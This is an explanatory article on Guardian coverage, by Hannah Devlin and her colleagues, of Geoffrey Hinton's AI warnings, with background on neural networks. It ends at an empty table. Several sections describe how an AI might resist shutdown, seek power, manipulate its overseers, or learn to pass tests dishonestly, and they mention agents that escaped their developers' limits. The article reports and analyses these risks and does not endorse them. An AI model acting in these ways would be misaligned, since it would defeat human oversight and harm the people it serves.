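# Hannah Devlin's Guardian reporting on Geoffrey Hinton's AI warnings

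## Who is Hannah Devlin, and who at the Guardian reported Hinton's warnings?

Hannah Devlin is a British journalist and the science correspondent of the Guardian, a national newspaper in London. Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has since said repeatedly that it could escape human control and might wipe out humanity. The Guardian has reported on his warnings for more than three years, mostly in articles by other reporters. Only one article mentioning Hinton is known to have appeared under Devlin's byline since his resignation. It was published on 3 May 2023, a day after the paper reported that he had quit.

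### Devlin's training and beat

Devlin took a physics degree at Imperial College London in 2004 and then a doctorate at Oxford. Her 2008 thesis was on physiological variability in functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen levels. In 2006, before finishing the thesis, she reported for the Times on a British Science Association media fellowship. She later spent a year at Research Fortnight, a trade publication on research policy and funding, and in 2009 the Times gave her a permanent job. The RSA's *Hannah Devlin*, a short profile from those years, lists her as the newspaper's science editor.

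Devlin moved to the Guardian in 2015. She also presents its science podcast, Science Weekly, according to the Centre for Investigative Journalism's speaker page, *Hannah Devlin*, for a workshop on academic misconduct and the business of science. The workshop's premise was that scientists have biases, conflicts of interest and money worries like anyone else, and that some of what they do needs exposing.

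Devlin's everyday reporting is broad and leans towards living things. Her author page at the Canadian news site National Observer, *Hannah Devlin*, includes stories about a pheromone that stops locusts eating each other, how whales make loud sounds a kilometre underwater, soaps that attract mosquitoes, an emperor penguin colony that scientists spotted by satellite, and an attempt to toilet-train calves.

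Much of her other reporting is about medicine. Bridgehead, a communications firm that tracks health reporting, found her byline on 11 of its 29 topics between November 2025 and August 2026, including cancer, dementia, maternity care and assisted dying, according to its *Hannah Devlin*. Eleven of the fifteen people on its list of her most-quoted sources are academics. Bridgehead searches only for health and social care stories, so its count would normally exclude an article on AI risk and can't establish whether she also wrote about AI in those months.

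### Hinton and the neural network

When Hinton left Google, the Guardian's headline called him "the Godfather of AI", as Paul Taylor observed in *T for Transformer*, an essay in the London Review of Books. The nickname comes from Hinton's work on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections.

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs. It receives each photograph as a list of numbers. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and passes a result forward until the last layer produces an answer. At first the answers are little better than guesses. Training compares each answer with the correct label, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce that error. After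 many photographs the network does well, although nobody has written a rule for what a cat looks like. Computer scientists call the backward step backpropagation. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised it in a 1986 paper. Hinton has credited Rumelhart with the basic idea, and other researchers had worked out versions of it earlier.

According to Paul Taylor, the networks of that time had only three or four layers and could handle data with ten or twenty features, whereas an image has millions. The breakthrough with images came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with AlexNet, a much larger network that they had trained on two ordinary graphics cards. Google bought the three men's company the following March for $44m, and Hinton worked for both Google and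 the university until his resignation ten years later. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, an American physicist who had designed an early kind of neural network.

Late in his career, Hinton became alarmed about how soon general-purpose AI, meaning a system able to do most of the mental work a person can, might arrive. He used to think it was at least 30 to 50 years away. In March 2023 he told the American broadcaster CBS that it might be less than 20. Two months later he resigned from Google, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company.

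### Existential risk, loss of control and extinction odds

Some of the dangers Hinton talks about are familiar, such as lost jobs and criminals with better tools. The most contested is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Such damage would include a future in which people survive but never again have a say in anything important.

Hinton argues that such an outcome could result from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system that acts against their interests. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a system may adopt subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help it reach the goal it was given. Whatever its task, a system is usually more likely to finish if it keeps running, and more likely still if it has more computing power or wider access. It therefore has a reason to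 avoid being switched off, even though no programmer gave it one. In September 2026 Hinton said that an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", in remarks that Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He said that such systems are at present mainly concerned with achieving the goal people give them, not with human well-being.

The argument leads to extinction only if the system can plan and has the means to act on its plan, and the people in charge fail to notice or fail to stop it. A weak system could form the same subgoal and fail to achieve it. The discussion therefore often concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, because human overseers would then be the weaker party. There is now some evidence for the earlier steps. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own,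 escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an episode that Constantin (2026) mentions in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Those systems acted outside the bounds their developers set, but the episode falls far short of showing that people could not regain control, let alone that such systems would set out to kill anyone.

Extinction odds are a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity within a stated time. Hinton has put his at 10% to 20% over the coming decades. There are no past cases from which to derive such a number, so it reflects how worried one well-informed person is. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the estimate "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific.

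Both men can be right. The percentage isn't based on a measurement, but it might still be sensible to take precautions against a danger that can't be measured if the possible loss is large enough. A newspaper that prints the percentage without the period leaves out half of the estimate, because ten per cent within 30 years is a more alarming claim than ten per cent at some point in the future.

### Who wrote the Guardian's stories

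Seven articles, including Devlin's, make up the core of the Guardian's coverage of Hinton from his resignation to the end of 2026.

| Date | Byline |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | Josh Taylor and Alex Hern |
| 3 May 2023 | Hannah Devlin |
| 4 May 2023 | Alex Hern |
| October 2024 | Ian Sample |
| 27 December 2024 | Dan Milmo |
| 13 October 2026 | Leyland Cecco |
| November 2026 | Robert Booth |

Josh Taylor and Hern reported the resignation. Two days later, Hern reported Hinton's account of the prominent people asking for his help. Sample covered the Nobel Prize, and Milmo covered Hinton's estimate of the odds of human extinction. Cecco interviewed Hinton in Toronto, which Constantin independently confirms. Booth's article is the latest of the seven.

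Devlin's piece covered a parliamentary hearing at which Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, talked about AI. It gave Hinton a single sentence and is the only one of the seven articles that was not about him. The Independent's report of the same hearing, *AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution*, also mentioned Hinton's departure from Google, which was still fresh news that week. The other six articles do not carry Devlin's name, so their choice of quotations and emphasis is evidence about her colleagues and their editors rather than about her.

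### Science reporters and technology reporters

This pattern may partly reflect how the Guardian divides its subjects. The paper seems to have treated Hinton's prize as science news, but mostly not his criticism of the AI industry. Its website lists three of the stories (the resignation, Hern's follow-up and Milmo's on extinction odds) under Technology, and Cecco's interview, in which Hinton also attacked Donald Trump, under US news. Sample, who wrote the Nobel story, is the paper's science editor and joined from New Scientist in 2003, according to Common Dreams' *Ian Sample*. A physics prize is an obvious subject for someone in that post.

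The Guardian has not always drawn the line in the same place. In May 2015, Hinton told the paper that Google was close to algorithms capable of natural conversation and even flirtation, as Android Authority (2015) reported at the time. That interview ran in the Science section, according to the link in a reader's mailing-list post that week, *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (Barry, 2015). Perhaps the Guardian still treated neural networks as laboratory research in 2015, and by 2023 treated them as a story about large companies and what governments should do about them. But two dates and a handful of section labels are thin evidence for that.

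A label also shows only where an article sits on the website, not why an editor gave the story to one reporter rather than another, and Guardian reporters do write outside their usual subjects. In August 2017, Devlin and Hern wrote an article together about the shortage of women in technology, after a Google employee's memo on the subject caused a public row. The 2023 hearing was about AI, but it was also a natural assignment for a science correspondent because the witness was a former chief scientific adviser and the MPs questioning him sat on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

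## What did Hinton tell the Guardian about the dangers of AI in 2015?

Hinton told the Guardian in May 2015 that surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) worried him more than killer robots did. The remark came near the end of "Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence", published on 21 May. Devlin wrote the article. Marcus and Davis list it under her name, with the same title and date, in *Bibliography for Rebooting AI*, the source list for their book on building AI that people can trust. The article therefore shows how she covered the subject before Hinton changed his mind about the danger.

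Most of the article was about a way of turning sentences into numbers and what Hinton thought computers would be able to do with it.

### The ten-year forecast

The article opens with Hinton's forecast that computers would have "common sense" within a decade. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge people use without noticing. For example, someone who hears that a friend forgot her umbrella and arrived soaked assumes it rained, though nobody mentioned rain. Programs in 2015 were bad at such inferences.

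Hinton was optimistic because of what he called thought vectors. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Each word gets its own vector, which works as a set of coordinates in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. A sentence is then a path from word to word through that space, and a neural network can reduce the path to a single vector, the thought vector. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said he had been arguing since the early 1980s that words should be vectors.

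### Paris minus France plus Italy

Hinton gave the example that if you take the vector for Paris, subtract the one for France and add the one for Italy, you get Rome. Here is the sum with invented vectors of three numbers each. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning.

| Word | Invented vector | Similarity to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (9, 1, 8) | 0.65 |
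| France | (8, 1, 2) | 0.42 |
| Italy | (1, 8, 2) | 0.86 |
| Rome | (2, 9, 7) | 0.99 |
| Milan | (2, 9, 4) | 0.94 |
| Berlin | (1, 1, 8) | 0.79 |

Paris minus France is (1, 0, 6), which is roughly the difference between a capital and its country. Adding Italy gives (2, 8, 8). No word has exactly that vector, so the program looks for the nearest one. The last column gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For Rome, this is the sum of the products of the matching numbers (2×2 + 8×9 + 8×7 = 132) divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths (√132 × √134), which comes to 0.99, the highest in the table.

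Nobody has to tell the network what a capital is, because the relationship emerges from patterns in a large body of text, as *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025) explains. In one version of the training, the network receives a word and predicts the words around it, and each error leads to a small change in the numbers. Paris and Rome appear near similar words, so they end up with similar vectors.

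The sum about Rome had already appeared as an example in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), which tested the method on 19,544 questions of the same type. The best model, trained on six billion words of news, got about 66% right, with even synonyms counted as mistakes. But the program had some help, because it excluded the words in the question from its possible answers. If Paris and France have very similar vectors, subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. Without the exclusion, the word nearest to the result may then be Italy.

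Hinton accurately described one of the method's successes, but the method also produced wrong answers, some of them odd. When asked for the French equivalent of Japan's sushi, one of the smaller models produced tapas. Given Microsoft and its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, it matched Google with Yahoo.

### From words to sentences

Google researchers had also built something close to a thought vector. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained one network to read an English sentence word by word and turn it into 8,000 numbers, and a second network to turn those numbers into French. They used 12 million sentences with human translations. A group of five such systems scored 34.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. An older system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3, and the best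 system of the time scored 37.0.

The 8,000 numbers captured some of the meaning. They changed when the order of the words changed the sense, but not much when a sentence went from active to passive. But the system replaced words outside its limited vocabulary with a placeholder, including the surname of Ulrich Hackenberg, an Audi board member.

This is still far from common sense. A network can translate the sentence about the umbrella without inferring that it rained. Hinton's forecast would come true only if methods like these could produce reasoning as well as translation, which was uncertain in 2015.

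It turned out to be a good one. By May 2025 chatbots could hold a long conversation on almost any subject and would normally infer the rain. The large language models behind them still turn words into vectors, but they keep many vectors for a sentence instead of one. The word arithmetic that Hinton had found remarkable had become a classroom exercise. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* includes a short program that students can use to test analogies about electrons and protons.

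There is no agreed test for common sense, and the models of 2025 still made some mistakes that a child would not. But other experts' predictions had been much less accurate. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said it would take at least twenty years of research before a machine could describe the content of an image, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs.

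### Hauser's genie problem

Devlin also quoted Hermann Hauser, who co-founded the Cambridge company Acorn Computers. He talked about the "genie problem", in which machines do exactly what people ask, but people are not very good at asking for the right thing. Hauser thought Hinton and others might be on the way to solving it.

That was a reasonable hope for the software of the time. A travel website that only matches the words in "somewhere warm, not too far" will return many useless pages, while a program that understands the sentence could work out what the customer wants.

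Other people were already using the genie to describe a danger. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the outcome may be very bad. For example, if a driverless taxi's only objective is to make the journey as short as possible, it will put passengers in any amount of extra danger to save a second, because their safety has no weight in that objective. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought such worries to a wide audience, also compared AI to a genie, telling the New Yorker that in almost all genie stories a careless wish turns into a curse.

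Better language skills would not fix the taxi. It could understand that its passengers wanted to arrive alive and still take the corner at full speed, because knowing what people want is different from having it as the objective. Hauser was talking about the knowledge, but he had a point, since a machine can't pursue what people want unless it can find out what that is. Five years later, Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, described one scientist's plan to avoid the consequences of literal obedience by teaching machines people's real desires.

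In Devlin's article, the genie illustrates a shortcoming of the software of the time that Hinton's research might fix. Readers would have had no reason to connect it with the later passage on danger.

### Musk's warning and Hinton's reply

That passage starts from a warning by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or ten at most. Musk had posted it in November 2014 as a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. The comment soon disappeared from the site, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

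In his comment, Musk wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought that January, had no idea how fast the field was moving. He was concerned that digital superintelligences might escape onto the internet. He did not mention robots. The press added them, with Business Insider announcing in the headline of *ELON MUSK* that killer robots would arrive within five years.

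Hinton replied that the NSA worried him more than killer robots, the popular version of the warning about AI. Two years earlier, the Guardian had begun publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which showed the agency collecting phone and internet data on an enormous scale. An agency can intercept far more messages than its staff can read, but software that understands language, which Hinton was helping to develop, would remove much of that limit.

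Hinton's reply was about misuse, in which people do harm with a system that works as they intend, while Musk was worried about loss of control. A person can fear misuse more and still think loss of control is a serious danger, so the reply did not really address whether Musk was right.

In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that started the debate on Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) had made a fuller case for worrying about people instead of autonomous machines. He imagined cheap drones that could find and kill someone. He argued that it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, because society would have to deal with the drones in any case. This argument is persuasive if the algorithm is no more capable than the teenagers, but less so if it can make its own plans and find other equipment after somebody takes the drones away.

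Musk's ten-year period ended in November 2024, six months before Hinton's. Musk's forecast is harder to judge than Hinton's because "something seriously dangerous" is so vague.

### How the article handled the risk

The headline and the summary line beneath it promise human-like intelligence, and common sense within a decade, but mention no danger. An educational technology blog at Dawson College in Montreal reposted only those two lines and a link, so people who read just the post would not have known that the article discussed risk. Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, so Devlin may not have chosen these lines.

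The order of the text was probably more Devlin's own choice. Hinton explains his research at length before Musk appears. By then Hinton is clearly the authority on the subject, while Musk is a businessman whose view comes from an old internet comment, with no chance to respond. Hinton also worked for Google, which owned the company that Musk's comment had singled out.

Several scientists could have argued for concern. Stuart Russell, who wrote about the genie on Edge, co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Martin Rees, a Cambridge astrophysicist, had written about AI in London's Evening Standard that January. The New Yorker also described a conference in Puerto Rico early that year that led to an open letter in which many prominent researchers called for more work to make AI "robust and beneficial". If Devlin had quoted any of them, readers would have seen that experts disagreed. Because Musk was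 the only worried person in it, the story looked more like an expert calming down an outsider. But a short news story about a research method has limited room for that debate, and Devlin did at least raise the question.

Hinton had darker views than the ones the Guardian printed. At a Royal Society conference in London the same year, he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He said political systems would "use it to terrorize people", a stronger form of his worry about surveillance. He also doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. When the New Yorker's reporter, Raffi Khatchadourian, asked him about this, Hinton compared it to a child trying to control its parents and said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

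## How did Devlin report Hinton's warning after he left Google?

Devlin reported Hinton's warning in one sentence of her article of 3 May 2023, "AI 'could be as transformative as Industrial Revolution'", which was about the evidence Sir Patrick Vallance had given to a House of Commons committee that morning. She wrote that Hinton had raised the same concern as Vallance about AI distorting the truth. She left out his larger fear, that machines would become more intelligent than people, although he had just explained it to several news organisations.

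### The resignation

The New York Times broke the news on Monday 1 May. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator, Lazarus (2023) described meeting Hinton ten minutes after the announcement. Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months. He compared AI to aliens whose landing people had failed to notice "because they speak very good English", and said he now believed AI could wipe out humanity.

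Hinton's most immediate worry was misinformation. He expected that the average person would "not be able to know what is true any more", according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world*, an Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post. He also thought AI would take over jobs such as paralegal and personal assistant. In his view, competition between the big technology companies was making all this worse by pushing them to release products too fast. He found it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing the technology, and The Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google* also carries that quotation.

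Hinton objected to one thing in the New York Times article, the suggestion that he had left Google in order to criticise it. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he denied this on Twitter the same day, writing that "Google has acted very responsibly". His warning was about the whole technology rather than Google, and it included his own contribution, which he said he partly regretted.

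### Why he changed his mind

Hinton had sharply shortened his estimate of how long machines would take to overtake people, partly because AI was progressing so quickly. He told people to compare the AI of five years earlier with the AI of 2023, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". This extrapolation has held up well so far, though extrapolations like it can easily fail because progress may slow down.

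His other reason was that copies of a digital system can share what they learn. He compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned. Suppose two identical copies of a neural network each have a certain connection at a strength of 0.50, and each copy trains on different text. The first copy's text alone would raise the connection by 0.04, and the second's would lower it by 0.02. Averaging these changes gives a rise of 0.01, so both copies move to 0.51, and each now reflects text that only the other has processed. The same thing happens at every other connection. People can't do this, because no two brains are wired alike. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the pupil has to work out what the words mean.

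Hinton also pointed out that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the language models of the time had a trillion at most, yet the models contained far more knowledge than any one person. He suspected that they had a better way of learning than the brain does. That doesn't quite follow, because the models were also trained on far more text than a person encounters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, while a child of twelve has probably heard fewer than 100 million words, so the child still seems to learn more per word. This objection doesn't undermine the argument about copies, though, because sharing is what lets a digital system process so much text.

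### The Guardian's first report

The Guardian's news report, by Josh Taylor and Alex Hern, appeared on 2 May. Its opening sentence gave Hinton's reasons for leaving as misinformation, jobs and the "existential risk" from a true digital intelligence. Taylor and Hern took his words from his interviews with the New York Times and the BBC, including his comparison with the 10,000 people and his fear that authoritarian leaders would use chatbots to manipulate voters. They also reported that he had considered Google a "proper steward" of AI until Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, threatening Google's search business.

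Most of the other people in the report were worried too. Elon Musk had said he fell out with Google co-founder Larry Page because Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. Valérie Pisano, the head of the Quebec research institute Mila, said no other industry would get away with releasing a technology first and making adjustments later. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, advised people to question any audio or video they came across. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked Hinton and said the company remained committed to a responsible approach.

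Nobody in Devlin's report argued that Hinton was wrong about the existential risk, though some well-qualified people thought he was, including Yann LeCun, one of the two researchers who had shared the Turing Award with him. In a New Statesman profile of Hinton that June, Lambert (2023) reported that LeCun believed AI would bring positive change, while the other researcher, Yoshua Bengio, shared Hinton's fears.

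### Vallance's evidence and Devlin's article

Devlin's article came out the next day. Vallance had trained as a doctor and run research and development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline before he became the government's chief scientific adviser, a post he had left in April. The hearing was his farewell to the committee. Only 11 of the 76 numbered questions in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of the session, were about AI. Much of the rest was about covid, research funding and the shortage of scientists in the civil service.

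Katherine Fletcher, one of the MPs, asked what the committee should look at in its AI inquiry. Vallance named three concerns for society: how people would tell what was true, what would happen to jobs, and what would happen when AI systems did things nobody expected. The Press Association, a news agency, covered the same session, and its report ran on the website of the radio station LBC. The table compares the two articles with what Vallance said.

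| Subject | Vallance at the hearing | Devlin | Press Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | His first concern, and "the most immediate" | With a mention of Hinton | Several quotations, no link to Hinton |
| Jobs | His second concern | Opening | Opening |
| Unexpected behaviour | His third concern, perhaps longer-term | Yes, with "potential existential threats" | Yes, without "existential" |
| Benefits, such as better medical imaging | "The starting point" | After the risks | Second paragraph |
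| A British rival to ChatGPT | Not a good use of money | Yes | No |
| A halt by one country alone | Not sensible | Yes | Yes |
| International action and regulation | For an international position, and for care over how people apply AI | No | Yes |

Devlin and the other reporter both led with jobs. A comparison with the Industrial Revolution makes a good first line, but Vallance applied it only to jobs, while the Guardian's headline applied it to AI in general, and the word "transformative" was not his. He also said that the Industrial Revolution had at first reduced economic output. British output actually kept growing, though slowly, while wages lagged behind for decades, which is arguably a more worrying precedent for workers than a fall in output.

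Devlin made Vallance's advice on jobs sound more urgent than it was. She wrote that he wanted Britain to "act immediately" and that he had suggested a national review of the sectors most at risk. He had told the MPs that "we need to get ahead of that", then asked which jobs AI would affect most and what the plans for retraining were. Earlier he had said that jobs needed thought "over a slightly longer timeframe", and he called the danger to truth the most immediate one. It was reasonable to treat a former adviser's questions as recommendations, since he clearly wanted somebody to answer them, but they were less urgent than Devlin suggested. Fox News opened an article with a very similar line about Vallance urging politicians to act immediately, probably taken from the Guardian, because the Press Association report has nothing like it.

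Devlin supported the point about jobs with an example from IBM, whose chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had said that week that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office work that AI could do. He thought AI could replace 30% of about 26,000 such jobs, or about 7,800, within five years. Vallance had not mentioned IBM. The addition was sensible because it gave readers a concrete case, though one company's plan is weak evidence of the effect on employment as a whole.

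Talking about covid in the same hearing, Vallance complained that nothing in the current media would encourage anyone to publish a story saying there was nothing to see, and that this skewed coverage towards "excitement and controversy".

### The sentence about Hinton

Nobody at the hearing mentioned Hinton, so Devlin made the link between him and Vallance herself. The link was fair, because Vallance asked "how do you determine what is true and what is not", which is very close to what Hinton had said two days earlier. Vallance told the MPs that nothing in his list of concerns was new. In the Press Association report, Hinton appears only as background, as someone who had quit Google and found some of the dangers "quite scary". Devlin told her readers a little more by connecting him with a particular danger.

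Vallance and Hinton saw that danger somewhat differently, though. Vallance spoke of people "inadvertently" mistaking AI output for something else, and suggested marking it where appropriate. Hinton was thinking of bad actors, who have every reason to leave the mark off. A label helps with an honest publisher's illustration but does very little about a forged video of a politician. A reader of Devlin's article could easily have concluded that Hinton was warning of a problem with a fairly simple technical fix.

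Devlin opened with jobs but did not mention there that Hinton had also warned about them. She also left out his fear of machines more intelligent than people, his reasons for changing his mind, and his criticism of the race between companies. Her short report was about somebody else's evidence and did not have room for all of this. The Guardian had covered most of it the day before, so the omission matters more for anyone who read only her article.

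### Whose word was "existential"?

Vallance did not say the word. It does not appear in the transcript or in the Press Association report, which is useful confirmation because the agency's reporter worked from the live hearing. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023) was published on 25 May, three weeks after both articles, which probably explains small differences such as "computer power" in the agency's report and "compute power" in the transcript.

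Vallance said that AI systems might "start to do things that you really did not expect". He added that people had different views on how far that could go, and that the MPs should find out what assumptions lay behind those views. One possible answer is extinction, so "potential existential threats" is a reasonable guess at part of what he meant. But the phrase came from Devlin or an editor, and it is more definite than anything Vallance said.

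Tracey Crouch, another MP, gave him a clear chance to say more when she said that some of the reporting on AI had been "end of days" stuff and asked how he would reassure ordinary people. He began with the benefits, including better medical imaging, then discussed truth and jobs, and ended with the hope that patients might get more time with their doctors, without returning to unexpected behaviour.

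Hinton, however, had told the BBC that machines more intelligent than people would pose an "existential risk", and Taylor and Hern quoted him. Devlin's article mentioned both Hinton and existential threats, but she linked him to misinformation. Readers could not tell from the article that Hinton, the best-known scientist in it, was also one of the main people raising the existential threat.

### A British ChatGPT and a halt to development

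Towards the end of the AI questions, Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether Britain should have its own capability instead of depending on foreign companies. Vallance thought Britain should be able to test other people's models and find their weaknesses. He did not think the state should try to build a better language model than existing ones, and compared the idea to past attempts to invent a new internet. When Clark replied that other witnesses had recommended a national effort, Vallance said they might be right.

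His remark about a halt came after several technology leaders signed an open letter in March calling on all AI laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems for at least six months. Hinton had not signed it because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked there. At the hearing, Graham Stringer, an MP who opposed a pause, asked whether its supporters were wrong, given that China would carry on. Vallance answered that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem very sensible.

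This is an argument against one country stopping alone, not against a pause that every country observes, which is closer to what the letter had asked for. Vallance had just told Fletcher that no country could protect itself individually and that an international position was needed. He also said he would regulate only the application of the technology, not its advance, so he was not calling for an international pause. Devlin left out both remarks, so her readers learned that he was against Britain stopping by itself but not what he wanted governments to do together.

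### Later articles

No later article by Devlin that mentions Hinton has been found, though one may exist. One obvious occasion was the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park, six months after Fletcher asked Vallance whether AI needed an international conference like the ones on climate change. Another was Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024, which was in physics, the subject of Devlin's first degree, but Ian Sample wrote the Guardian's main story. The paper's latest story on Hinton, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026), was also by a colleague of Devlin's. It reported Hinton's view that people might turn out to have been better off without AI.

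## What did other Guardian reporters write about loss of control, extinction odds and regulation?

Devlin's colleagues covered the parts of Hinton's warning that her 2023 article left out. In May 2023, Alex Hern explained why Hinton thought people might lose control of AI. Ian Sample included the warning in an October 2024 story about a physics prize, and Dan Milmo reported Hinton's estimate of the odds of extinction that December. By autumn 2026, when Leyland Cecco and Robert Booth interviewed him, Hinton also had proposals for governments.

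### Hern's interview and the argument about control

Hern's story of 4 May 2023, about the prominent people who wanted Hinton's help, came from a longer interview that the Guardian ran the next day. The interview's headline used Hinton's remark about neural networks that people had discovered the secret of immortality, but not for themselves. The strengths of a network's connections are numbers, so a company can save them and load them onto new computers when the old ones break, whereas a person's knowledge dies with the brain. This is also why copies of a network can pool what they learn, which was the point about 10,000 people that Hinton made all that week.

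In this argument, machines that know more than anyone become dangerous when they are given a goal. Hinton told the BBC that week that someone like Vladimir Putin might let robots create their own subgoals, and that one of these could be to get more power. By September 2026 he had a better example, in which an AI system is told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, Ma reported. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world.

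Having more control helps an AI system with almost any task, from scheduling a hospital's operations to investing a pension fund, because fewer people can overrule it. Hinton thought that even a very benevolent superintelligence would sometimes push people aside, and that a system much smarter than us would often take control simply because "that's the way to get stuff done".

The last step is that people might be unable to stop it. Hinton asked Hern to imagine something that was as far above us in intelligence as we are above a frog, and that had read every book ever written on manipulating people. An off switch is little help if the system can talk the person in charge out of using it. Hinton later told BBC radio that he knew of only one good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, and that evolution had put a lot of work into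 that.

The carbon dioxide example partly undermines the argument, because a more intelligent system wouldn't misunderstand people so crudely. But it could still know what people want without caring about it, like the taxi that takes the corner at full speed. The shortage of examples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody designed wolves or chimpanzees to serve a weaker species, while a company can choose how to train a model and test it thousands of times before anyone depends on it.

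Hinton doubts that training is reliable enough for this. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including lies and cruelty, and developers then reward the behaviour they prefer. In Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview, he compares this to a child who grows up among liars and whose parents then insist on honesty. The rewards may also teach a capable system to pass the test rather than to be honest. He suggested showing models good behaviour first and bad behaviour later, but this is still only an idea for research.

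Hern also reported that Hinton was unsure about the timing. Hinton thought machines would probably overtake people in five to 20 years, but wouldn't rule out one or two years, or a hundred. He said language models might stall once they had used up all the text on the web.

### Sample's Nobel story

Sample wrote in his first sentence that the 2024 physics prize had gone to two researchers who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, one of whom later warned of its potential harms. The rest of the story was mainly about what they had invented.

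John Hopfield's network could store patterns and restore a damaged one. Hinton won for work on the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with colleagues in the 1980s. Its units switch on and off at random, with odds that depend on their connections. The odds follow a formula physicists use for the energies of molecules in a gas.

To train the machine, a program measures how often each pair of units is on together, both when training examples fix the state of some units and when the network runs freely. If two units are on together 70% of the time with examples and 50% without, the program strengthens their connection in proportion to the difference, 0.2. Once these differences have almost disappeared, the network produces patterns that resemble the examples when it runs freely.

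Today's chatbots learn by backpropagation instead, so the prize was for a predecessor of the systems Hinton now worries about. It shows that he understands neural networks very well, but not that the Nobel committee examined his forecasts. A reader could easily assume the committee did when a sentence mentions both the prize and the forecasts.

Hinton linked the two subjects himself when he spoke to reporters by phone on the day of the award. Like Vallance, he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, but said AI would exceed people in intellectual ability rather than physical strength. He expected it to improve health care, but worried about it getting out of control.

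### The odds of extinction

On 27 December 2024, former chancellor Sajid Javid, who was guest-editing BBC Radio 4's Today programme, asked Hinton whether he still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten. "Not really, 10 to 20," Hinton answered. Javid said the number was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied, adding that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. A blog post from the same day, *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), includes the exchange and credits the Guardian.

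The Guardian's headline on Milmo's report said that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity over the next 30 years, meaning that he now thought it more likely. Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024) also treated his answer as an increase. That's defensible, because the midpoint of 10% to 20% is higher than his earlier 10%, and Hinton half agreed when Javid pressed him. But he had begun by saying that his view had not really changed, so "shortens odds" suggests a more deliberate revision than listeners heard. Milmo also described the earlier 10% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which could include disasters that leave many people alive, so the two figures may not cover the same event.

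Hinton has given several figures, and they are hard to compare.

| Date | Figure | Period | Event | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
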